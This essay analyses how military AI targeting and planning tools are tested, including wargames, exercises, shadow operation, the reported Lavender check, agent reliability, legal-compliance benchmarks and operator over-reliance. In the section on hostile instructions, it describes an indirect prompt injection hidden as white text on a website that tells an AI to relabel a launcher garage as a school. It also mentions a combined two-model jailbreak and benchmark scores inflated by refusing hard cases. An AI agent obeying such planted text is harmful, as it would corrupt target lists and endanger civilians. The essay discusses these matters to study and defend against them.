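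Officials and reporters give very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times as fast (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said the machine produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. The times alone differ by a factor of 120, but Breaking Defense compared the number of plans produced per unit of time and got a factor of 400.

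None of these figures measures the quality of the plans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", giving the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. Ohlund said about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. To confirm that forecast, testers would have to run the corrected software on new problems. DASH 2 wasn't set up for this, since developers often sat beside the crews and improved their code in response to feedback from 45-minute simulations.

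In DASH 3, in September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its courses of action met that standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Neither article names the judges or gives their definition of "viable" or the number of scenarios, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

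The missing number affects how far below 97% the true rate could be. If the 97% stands for 32 valid plans out of 33, the true rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. If it stands for 320 out of 330, the lower limit is about 95%. Both limits assume that the plans were independent. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the best score in a group tends to overstate that tool's true rate. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and judges scored 20 plans from each, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one tool scored 95% or better by luck.

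Ohlund warned against reading too much into the comparison with people. He had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97% had reworked all of it into a form its software could process. In a war, somebody would have to keep reworking the data as it changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

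The experiment also didn't properly retest the fault Claude had described. The simulator could not fully model weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could do well in this test and still choose an infrared weapon for a cloudy day.

Later experiments have linked several tools. In May 2026, the Air Force chained three: one to identify objects, one to match them with weapons or other capabilities, and one to write the plans. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. One captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Chaining makes accuracy more important, since an error in the first tool passes to the next. If each of the three is right 90% of the time and their errors are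 independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later DASH, describes runs with and without the companies' tools but gives no accuracy figures.

Simulations like these are fairly easy to run. DASH 2, for example, took two weeks in an unclassified office. Moving a tool to the classified networks that crews use can take months of security checks.

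### Field exercises with an opposing force

In a field exercise, part of the army plays the enemy and tries to deceive the software with real vehicles in real weather. The organisers know where all the launchers are because their own troops placed them. They can also watch the whole staff at work, from the drone operator to the commander who signs off.

Exercises are expensive for the number of trials they provide. Two weeks with troops, aircraft and range time might give the testers 40 hidden launchers. Even if the software finds all 40, the testers can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 7%. Exercises are therefore better for learning how a system fails than for measuring how often, and testers learn the most when they make failure likely. The table lists six conditions that an enemy or the pace of war would impose.

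| Condition | How testers stage it | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | The opposing force parks half its launchers indoors or under nets | Detection rates for hidden and exposed launchers, separately |
| Decoys | It sets out inflatable launchers and drives lorries around them | How many decoys reach the target list, and how many real launchers they push down it |
| Jamming | Testers disrupt satellite navigation and radio | The distance between reported and true positions, because a correct label on the wrong building still produces a wrong target |
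| Corrupted data | They plant false or outdated entries, such as a food store still listed as a barracks | Whether anyone notices before the commander approves the target |
| Lost links | They cut the drone feed for 20 minutes | Whether the screen shows the age of the last image, and whether staff go on using it |
| Tempo | They raise the number of nominations from five an hour to 50 | The share of planted errors that staff catch at each rate |

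An enemy would use several of these at once, for example jamming the drones while moving launchers under nets. An exercise is too short to test all 64 combinations, so testers have to pick the few they consider most likely.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has run a series of targeting exercises called Scarlet Dragon since late 2020. It had completed at least ten rounds by the time Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps used the exercises to develop the Maven Smart System with technology companies. Repeated exercises with the software's future users are a good way to find faults, but they are weaker evidence of reliability because the developers have fitted the software to this corps and these exercises. A test by a different unit, on ground the developers have never seen, would be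 more convincing.

One published exercise result concerns the protection of civilians. The Pentagon claims that a map layer of the civilian environment for Maven and an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about that environment by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. An exercise is a good place to measure accuracy because organisers can place a mock clinic next to the shed and check whether it appears on the map.

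The opposing force in an exercise can only partly imitate an enemy, because it consists of the army's own soldiers, who must follow safety rules and mostly drive the army's own vehicles, on ranges where few people live. According to the review of Manson's book, Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Few exercise planners would have thought to include that combination before the war.

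### Silent running beside human staff

In silent running, the software receives live data from a real operation and stores its recommendations, while the staff work without seeing them. Analysts later compare the recommendations with the staff's decisions. This tests the software against the enemy's real disguises, the weather and the mix of military and civilian buildings, without anyone dying from its errors. It also provides a comparison group by recording what people decided about the same buildings without the software's help.

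To find out whether the software or the staff is more accurate, analysts need the ground truth only for the cases where they disagree. Suppose each classifies the same 1,000 buildings as military or civilian, and they agree on 940. They are either both right or both wrong about each of those, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other 60. If investigation shows that the software was right about 38 of the 60 and the staff about 22, the software got 16 more buildings right, a lead of 1.6 percentage points. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in 20.

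Some of the 940 agreements may be shared errors. If the software and the staff both rely on an old map that shows a barracks where there is now a food store, they will agree and both be wrong. Analysts therefore need to investigate a random sample of the agreements as well before they can say how accurate the software or the staff are.

These investigations are the main burden. Somebody has to send a scarce drone back to the shed, or find a source in the town, to check a building that nobody intends to attack. Some cases will stay unresolved. Silent running also cannot show what the staff would have done if they had seen the recommendations. They might have caught the software's mistakes or accepted them through automation bias. It cannot show how the enemy would react either, because the enemy has no reason to adapt to software that has not yet influenced a strike.

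### Live use in Ukraine and Gaza

The most direct public testimony from Ukraine comes from people who build semi-autonomous drones, which use the same kind of image recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets that are not hidden. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to her leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

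Matviyuk sells such systems, so he has little reason to exaggerate their weakness. But he estimated the figure in an interview, without giving the number of targets or defining "capture", and it covers only misses, not how often the software locks on to something civilian. Still, it suggests that a detection rate measured against exposed vehicles will greatly overstate how well the software finds vehicles hidden by an enemy who has had years to learn how.

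An accuracy figure has been reported for an AI system used in Gaza, but the sources disagree on almost everything related to it. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation based on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, that the Israeli military had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspects for assassination. According to a passage of the article reproduced by iSideWith, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas. The passage adds that about two weeks into the war, the army approved adopting the system's lists automatically. In an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), one source said that he would then spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

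If the account is accurate, the check's one real merit was its random sample. With 300 people in it, chance would shift the result by only three or four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that the checkers may have counted any affiliation with Hamas as correct. Under the Israeli military's own procedures, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. But Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration too, so a ministry clerk could have counted as a success. The checkers also judged affiliation from intelligence, which can be wrong in the same way as the system that draws on it.

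Shoker and Dorsey cite a reported list of 37,000 people. If a tenth were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per person, one reviewer would need about 206 hours to check the entire list. Checking that the target is male would catch only the errors where the system had marked a woman.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It says that an entry cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that a trained analyst must make the identification and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. The document does not give an error rate or mention the sample check.

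Much of this statement describes what the procedures require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of the war, so the procedures could exist even if officers did not follow them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The 90% figure is best treated as an allegation about how an army tested a system, not as a measurement of the system's accuracy.

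### What 400 strikes can show

Suppose an army has used the launcher software for three months and struck 400 of the buildings the software nominated. Assessors managed to examine 250 of the sites and confirmed that 240 had been military targets. The army reports 96% accuracy (240 of 250).

Nobody knows whether the other 150 were military targets. If none were, the accuracy over all strikes was 240 / 400 = 60%. If all were, it was 390 / 400 = 97.5%. The data are compatible with any value in this range. Unlike a confidence interval, the range would be just as wide with 4,000 strikes if the same share went unassessed.

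The army can report 96% only if it assumes that the unassessed sites resemble the assessed ones, and there are reasons to doubt that. Assessors get the clearest evidence where launchers stood in the open or where rockets exploded after the strike. A collapsed building in a town under enemy control is harder to examine and more likely to have been hit by mistake. If the software was right about only 80% of the unassessed sites, its overall accuracy was 90%.

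Even the 60% assumes that the 240 confirmations rest on more than a collapsed roof or the label already in the file.

The army could narrow the range by drawing 50 of the 150 sites at random and investigating each thoroughly, with interviews, open sources and new imagery. If 45 turned out to have been military, the best estimate for all 400 strikes would be 94%, and the range, allowing for chance in the draw, would shrink to about 90% to 96%. The original bias would return if the draw were not random or if sites that proved difficult to investigate were dropped from the sample.

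The 400 strikes are also weak evidence of the software's own accuracy, because the staff chose which of its nominations to strike. Suppose the software nominated 600 buildings and the staff rejected 200. If 96% of the buildings struck were military but all the rejected ones were civilian, only 384 of the 600 nominations, or 64%, were correct. The reported 96% would then depend heavily on the staff's review, and it could fall quickly if the army assigned fewer people to that review or gave them less time.

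Strike records do not include the targets the software missed, so they look the same whether the enemy had 400 launchers or 4,000. An increase in enemy fire from areas the software had searched would be a hint that it was missing launchers, but would not show what share it missed.

The data also don't show whether the software reduced the number of civilian buildings hit. To determine that, the army would need to know how many the same staff would have hit in the same three months without it. A comparison with an earlier campaign could mislead, because the terrain, the enemy and the rules for approving strikes will have differed. If several headquarters are due to receive the software, the army could choose at random which ones get it first and compare their results with those of the headquarters still waiting.

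Meanwhile, if launchers hidden in long sheds keep getting hit, the enemy will learn to move them to school yards or car parks and leave lorries at the sheds as bait. The first month's accuracy then reflects tactics the enemy no longer uses. An army that pools all three months into one figure may miss the decline in accuracy, so assessors should at least report each month separately.

### The case for testing in war

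Supporters of wartime testing can argue that no test range reproduces a real enemy. People discovered the models' failures over Ukrainian snow and Philippine jungle by using the models there. Supporters can also argue that if a new system would make fewer mistakes than human analysts, who were wrong 16% of the time in the Pentagon's comparison, delaying it would cause civilian deaths.

This argument holds only if the new system makes fewer mistakes, which nobody can show without a comparison group. In the only published comparison with human analysts, Maven made more mistakes than they did. Another objection to live testing is that its errors harm civilians who never agreed to take part, cannot withdraw and often gain nothing from the result. Doctors in a drug trial record what happens to their patients, but a family in the flour merchant's house may die in a strike that no one ever assesses.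 If that happens, the test does not produce the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

Silent running partly addresses this. It shows how the software performs with real snow, camouflage and towns before anyone acts on its advice. An army that goes straight to live use therefore has little excuse for discovering the software's failures in those conditions through strikes. The army can also record the live feeds and replay them to staff in an exercise, to test how they respond to the recommendations without putting anyone at risk.

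No rehearsal can reproduce the enemy's reaction to a system in use, but an army can choose which uses come first. It might begin by letting the software decide only where to send a reconnaissance drone, so that a false positive only wastes a flight. The enemy will start to adapt as soon as those flights lead to strikes, and analysts will see the software's errors while they still have time to correct them.

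## Testing language models and AI agents

When the launcher-recognition software labels a shed, testers who know what is inside can mark the label right or wrong. A language model given the same evidence writes a paragraph, which might say that lorries arrive after dark, that the pattern fits a launcher garage and that a strike before dawn would endanger the fewest people. Some of these statements may be true and others false, and the conclusion may be right even if one of the reasons is wrong. An AI agent built around such a model also chooses which steps to take, such as searching a database, requesting drone footage or passing part of the task to another agent, so testers have to judge the steps as well as the text.

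### Scoring a written assessment

Testers can split a model's paragraph into separate statements and check each against the evidence. Recommendations are harder to score, because two competent planners may rank the same three options differently. Testers can ask several experts to score the plans without telling them who or what wrote each one. If two experts agree on the best option in 70% of cases, a model that agrees with each of them equally often is doing about as well as another expert would.

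Experts are slow and expensive, so many testers have a second language model score from a checklist. Richard and colleagues collect evidence against relying on these model judges. In the first expert-annotated benchmark for judges of agent runs, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the checklist without changing its meaning also changed verdicts. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend model judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification.

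The wording of a question can also affect the model's answer. A model may answer "Is this shed a launcher garage?" differently from "What is this shed used for?" on the same evidence, because the first question suggests a conclusion. A trial that uses one carefully written question is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer the questions a tired officer types at night. Testers can collect real questions from exercises and put each case to the model in several of those wordings.

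### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Richard and colleagues cite studies that found substantial variation even at settings that users expect to give identical results.

Suppose testers submit the file on the shed 20 times. The model answers "probable launcher garage" 17 times and "insufficient evidence" three times. In a war, the staff would probably ask only once, and the answer they saw would depend on chance.

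Running 100 files five times each doesn't provide 500 independent trials, because the repeats add no new files. But the repeats can show whether the model's errors are spread evenly or concentrated in certain files. An average score of 90% could mean that the model is right 90% of the time on every file, or that it is always right on 80 files and right half the time on the other 20. In the second case, testers can look for what the 20 files have in common and warn the staff not to use the model on files like them.

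### Hostile instructions in retrieved text

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An enemy can exploit this with an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model will retrieve. For example, the enemy might post a notice on a local freight website with a line in white text on a white background that tells any AI system reading the page to record a launcher garage as a school. Another line could tell it to record a school as a launcher garage. Format checks on incoming data would pass both lines because they are ordinary sentences. If the agent keeps a memory, the false entry may affect its work long after the page is gone.

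Testers can measure how often planted instructions change an agent's results by giving it the same pages with and without those instructions and comparing many runs. This rate covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others.

Agents that choose their own sources also make ordinary tests harder to interpret. If an agent uses radar in fog and drone footage in clear weather, a lower score in fog could be due to the weather or to the change of source.

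### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues took their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

The first group concerns whether testers can specify the system in advance. They must be able to sort its behaviour into classes, anticipate its inputs and list the tools and other systems it will connect to. In one of the review's hypothetical cases, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a standard method would put them in the same class and test only one example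 from it.

The second group is about stability. Testers assume that repeated trials sample the same process, that results stay valid until someone changes the system, and that the system's objective stays fixed. Suppose an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area while officers come and go. Each new officer inherits the agent's stored notes, which mix observations with the agent's own inferences without marking which is which. The notes affect what the agent does next, but they did not exist when testers examined it. Since the software version is the same, nothing prompts a new test.

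The only assumption in the third group is that tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. A planning agent might assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each might return a sound plan, but if the plans assume different timetables, the conflict appears only when someone combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with fewer than 3% of attempts to obtain unsafe output. An attacker who used both models together succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a command system, but it shows that two models that pass separate tests can still fail when used together.

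The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. An agent that proposes new force allocations whenever a unit's status changes will produce the most proposals during the heaviest fighting, when the officer has the least time to review each one. Richard and colleagues do not assess this assumption further because that would require experiments with human operators.

### Ten steps at 98%

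Suppose an agent takes ten steps to write a strike proposal, and each step is 98% reliable. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With 20 steps, it falls to about 67%. To finish ten steps without an error 95% of the time, the agent would need to be about 99.5% reliable at each step.

The steps in a real run are not independent, because each uses the results of earlier ones. If the third step retrieves the coordinates of the wrong shed, the remaining seven may work perfectly and still produce a weapon choice and a civilian estimate for the wrong building. Steps that run on the same model can also share its weaknesses, so a final check by that model may miss the mistake. Sometimes a later step corrects an earlier error, and the run still ends with a good proposal.

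If testers know only that each of ten steps is correct in 98% of runs, the share of runs without any error could be anywhere from 80%, if no run contains more than one error, to 98%, if the errors all fall in the same runs. Clustering leaves more runs free of error, but the runs that fail contain more errors, and those errors may agree with one another. A reviewer who sees that the coordinates, the imagery and the weapon choice all match the same wrong building may take the agreement as confirmation.

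The 98% is also doubtful if testers gave each step clean inputs, because in use the agent supplies those inputs itself. Testers therefore need to score complete runs and record where each failed run first went wrong. To claim that fewer than 1% of proposals contain an error, they need 299 independent, error-free runs of the whole task, according to the earlier formula.

### Narrower claims that testers may still support

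Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims for the first three groups, in place of a broad claim that an agent is reliable. The table lists them in plain terms, with one way to gather evidence for each.

| Group | Narrower claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agent works within a stated role and stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions |
| Specification | Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks right | Review of the recorded steps |
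| Specification | A separate checker applies fixed rules before any high-consequence action | Attempts to get forbidden actions past it |
| Stability | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs with version, tools and memory held constant |
| Stability | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Reruns with one item in memory altered |
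| Stability | Corrections reach everything that depended on the wrong entry, in time for the mission | A planted error, followed by a correction and a search for remaining copies |
| Composition | Results for single agents hold for the team, or differ by a measured amount | The same scenarios with the agents organised in different ways |
| Composition | Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents | Altered messages and a record of their effects |
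| Composition | They can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults planted where one agent hands over to another |
| Composition | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring of the assembled system |

The claim about fixed rules is probably the most useful for the shed. Ordinary software could block any building from entering the strike list until an officer has recorded two separate sources, and the agent could not bypass this rule. Testers could check the software with established methods. But the rule would only count sources, so it would not detect whether both had copied the same mistaken report or assess whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

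Testers need to measure how much results normally vary between runs before they can support several of the other claims. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this variation. An army that compared two such designs on a single run each could easily buy the worse one.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge considerable limits to their review. They worked from public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they knew professionally or personally, so they may have missed solutions that already exist in classified programmes. Formal documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do. They inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods, without running experiments, and many of the proposed remedies have not been validated in command and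 control. The review therefore supports a conclusion about published testing methods, but not about whether any particular military system works.

### The testing commitment for Agent Network

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched a system of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. In the launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and state that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The announcement contains no pass mark, test conditions or dates.

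The project is also very broad. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads it, describes uses ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include predictive targeting, and that officials want to offer agents through a common network so that units need not build their own. But each new agent or data source would change the system that testers had examined. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology for the project, so testing each company's product separately would not be enough either.

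*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The Pentagon could address some of these concerns by publishing claims that a test could refute. For example, it could claim that a named version of an agent, given the same tools and files, ranks the same building first on its target list in at least 95% of repeated runs, or that instructions planted in its sources change the list in fewer than 1% of runs. Classified tests may already cover this, but the public commitment contains no claim that outsiders can check.

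### Language models in simulated wars

Public experiments on military planning are still scarce. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the shortage of published evaluations to security requirements and commercial secrecy. The Air Force's DASH experiments scored whether plans were viable and tactically valid, but the published results include no separate score for compliance with the law of war. Two academic projects have tried to measure such compliance.

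Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. He adapted the design from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that measured how far language models escalated a crisis. In each simulation, one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on 15 kinds of target: five military, five dual-use (such as power stations) and five civilian (such as hospitals and refugee camps).

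All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such choices per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall reports breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, which would correspond to 5 and 20 of a model's 30 simulations. He also assigned each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths, based on three historical incidents. For the strikes the models chose, the average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

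The menu makes these numbers hard to interpret. Each simulation had 252 choices (six countries making three choices in each of 14 turns), and random selection would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The models chose far fewer, though any deliberate attack on a hospital that has not lost its protection is unlawful. A real staff would not normally offer its planning software "civilian hospital" as an option. The more likely danger is that software mislabels a hospital as a command post and proposes it as a target, which this experiment could not test. Drinkall does not claim that his results predict how models adapted for military use will behave, and the three he tested are now old. His comparison is still useful because it shows that models given the same scenario can differ by a factor of almost four.

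*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three military lawyers turned legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to decide by majority vote whether each recommendation complied with the law. The table shows the results for the three best models and the weakest.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama-3.2-3B |
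|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that complied | 92.0% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 31.0% |
| Legal constraints named | 90.4% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 25.4% |
| Scenarios refused | 8.1% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 1.5% |

The gap between the large models and the small one is too wide to be an accident of scoring. The ranking of the top models is much less certain. If each answered scenario tested one constraint, chance could easily explain the 3.5-point difference between the first two. GPT-5.4 Pro refused about 25 scenarios and Claude about 11, so their scores cover different sets, and a model can raise its score by refusing the hard cases. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro were also two of the three judges, so each helped score its own answers. The paper dates all the tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so the dates or the model's name may be wrong.

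Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.85 to 0.64, which matters for a town like the one with the shed. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to use less memory, the share of its recommendations that complied with the law fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. A test of a full-size model in a data centre therefore does not cover a compressed copy on a laptop at the front.

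### Whether legal knowledge predicts lawful advice

In *WARBENCH*, the models that named more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to recognise a constraint. This is plausible, but most of the correlation comes from the difference between large and small models, and the small models were also worse at tactics. The correlation therefore does not show that teaching a given model more law would improve its recommendations.

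All nine models also complied with the constraint more often than they named it. Some recommendations may therefore have been lawful only by chance, for example because the best military option happened to avoid the hospital. Those models would fail to comply in a case where the best option did not avoid it.

Refusals are an even weaker guide. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that gave models openly unlawful orders and counted how often they refused. The test is a sensible minimum, but few staff officers will type an openly unlawful order. Li and colleagues found that refusals did not track compliance. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the comparably violent scenarios from the former Soviet region.

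A legal test also usually supplies the facts, such as that a building is a hospital, and the model has to apply the rule. In the targeting cycle, the hard part is often finding out that the building is a hospital. A model could answer every legal question correctly and still recommend bombing a hospital because an outdated file lists it as a barracks.

Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that AI decision-support systems can operate within the law, with independent auditors checking both the technology and how people use it. Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey note that AI companies set most of their own safety tests, and that international law and military decision support do not factor into whether a model is judged safe enough to sell. An Illinois bill, SB315, would require companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", but such frameworks have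 historically left out decision support.

Testers can compare a model's legal knowledge with its recommendations by testing both on the same case. They could ask the model what the law requires when a clinic is next to a garage that holds a launcher. In a separate session, they would ask for a strike plan without mentioning the law, once with the clinic in the file and once without it. The clinic should change the weapon, the timing or the recommendation to strike, or at least appear in the brief. Changing the name of the town should make no difference. Testers would have to repeat each version, because a single pair of answers could differ by chance. If the model recommended the same strike in 27 of 30 runs without the clinic and 25 of 30 with it, they would have no good evidence that the clinic affected the recommendation, even if the model had answered the legal question well.

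## Measuring whether operators trust the system too much or too little

After testing the software, an army still has to test the people who use it. It can measure whether the software's confidence figures are accurate, how much operators say they trust the software, and what they do when it is wrong. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. The launcher software might give a group of sheds a 90% chance of holding launchers when only 75% of them do. The officer on duty might say in a questionnaire that she is sceptical of the software, then approve everything it proposes when she is working at three in the morning.

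### Whether the stated confidence is accurate

A system is well calibrated when the confidence level attached to its outputs matches the share that prove correct. If 75 of 100 recommendations marked 90% certain are right, the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A well-calibrated system would almost never do that badly by chance. With only ten recommendations, though, it would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so testers need a fair number of recommendations at each confidence level.

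The Brier score combines many such results into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the same 100 recommendations, marked 90% or marked 75%, it is:

marked 90%: (75 × (0.9 − 1)² + 25 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 100 = 0.21

marked 75%: (75 × (0.75 − 1)² + 25 × (0.75 − 0)²) / 100 = 0.1875

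A lower Brier score is better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Reporting 75% for every recommendation scores better than an overconfident 90%, but it doesn't show the staff which 25 recommendations are wrong. Suppose the system instead marked 60 of them 95%, with 57 right, and the other 40 at 45%, with 18 right. It would still be right 75 times and well calibrated, but its Brier score would fall to about 0.13, and the staff would know which 40 to examine first.

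Calibration can also fail when the software is used in a new place. If half the objects on a test range are launchers, the odds that any one is a launcher start at even, and a correct "90%" means that the image has raised them to nine to one. Where one object in a hundred is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same image justifies only about 8% confidence. Changes in the images themselves can harm calibration as much, as with the experimental Air Force program that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time.

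When a language model writes "probable launcher garage" without giving a figure, testers must decide what probability "probable" stands for before they can check the model's calibration. They should also find out whether the officers who read the phrase take it to mean the same probability.

### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to estimate how much each one affects trust. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight.

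These answers can help an army decide what to tell officers about a system, but they are a poor guide to what officers will do with it. Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. Even this approval was only an attitude, since nobody had to accept or reject a target. Lushenko also warns that trust may be partly a performance, because military leaders set a culture and subordinates adapt to it. For example, an officer may score Maven highly on a questionnaire because their general often praises it.

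Researchers distinguish trust from appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Measuring either requires cases where the testers know the right answer and the operators do not.

### A test with planted errors

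Testers can build such cases by hiding known errors among correct recommendations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version of this test, in which physicians diagnose invented patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Some physicians, chosen at random, receive error-free suggestions, while others receive suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

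For the launcher software, testers could use a copy of the system that is not connected to any real strike list. They would plant errors that a careful operator could detect from the evidence on the screen, such as a shed labeled "launcher garage" whose footage shows workers unloading flour, because errors that nobody could detect would test only the software. The testers would randomly assign operators to different conditions, for example five minutes or 30 seconds per recommendation, and ten or 60 recommendations an hour. Another group would judge the same buildings without the software, because people also make mistakes on their own.

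Some operators should record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, so that testers can tell whether the advice changed their minds. Others should see the recommendation immediately, as they would in service, because recording a judgement first may itself make people more careful.

Suppose 50 of the software's 1,000 recommendations (5%) are wrong. Operators who catch 90% of these errors let five through, but if they catch only 40% under pressure, they let 30 through. The table also assumes that operators wrongly reject 2% of the correct recommendations in both cases, and compares them with someone who rejects 40% of all recommendations at random.

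| Result | Operators with time | Operators under pressure | Random rejection of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted (of 50) | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 950) | 19 | 19 | 380 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong | 0.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |

Random rejection catches as many errors as the hurried operators do, but it leaves the error rate unchanged at 5%. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wrong rejections.

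The share of planted errors in a test matters too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A test in which half the recommendations are wrong may keep operators far more alert than months of nearly faultless service would. Such a test could also make an improved system look safer than it is in use. Suppose an upgrade cut the software's errors from 50 to ten per 1,000, and staff relaxed until they caught only 40% of them. Six errors would get through, compared with five when alert staff caught 90% of the older version's errors.

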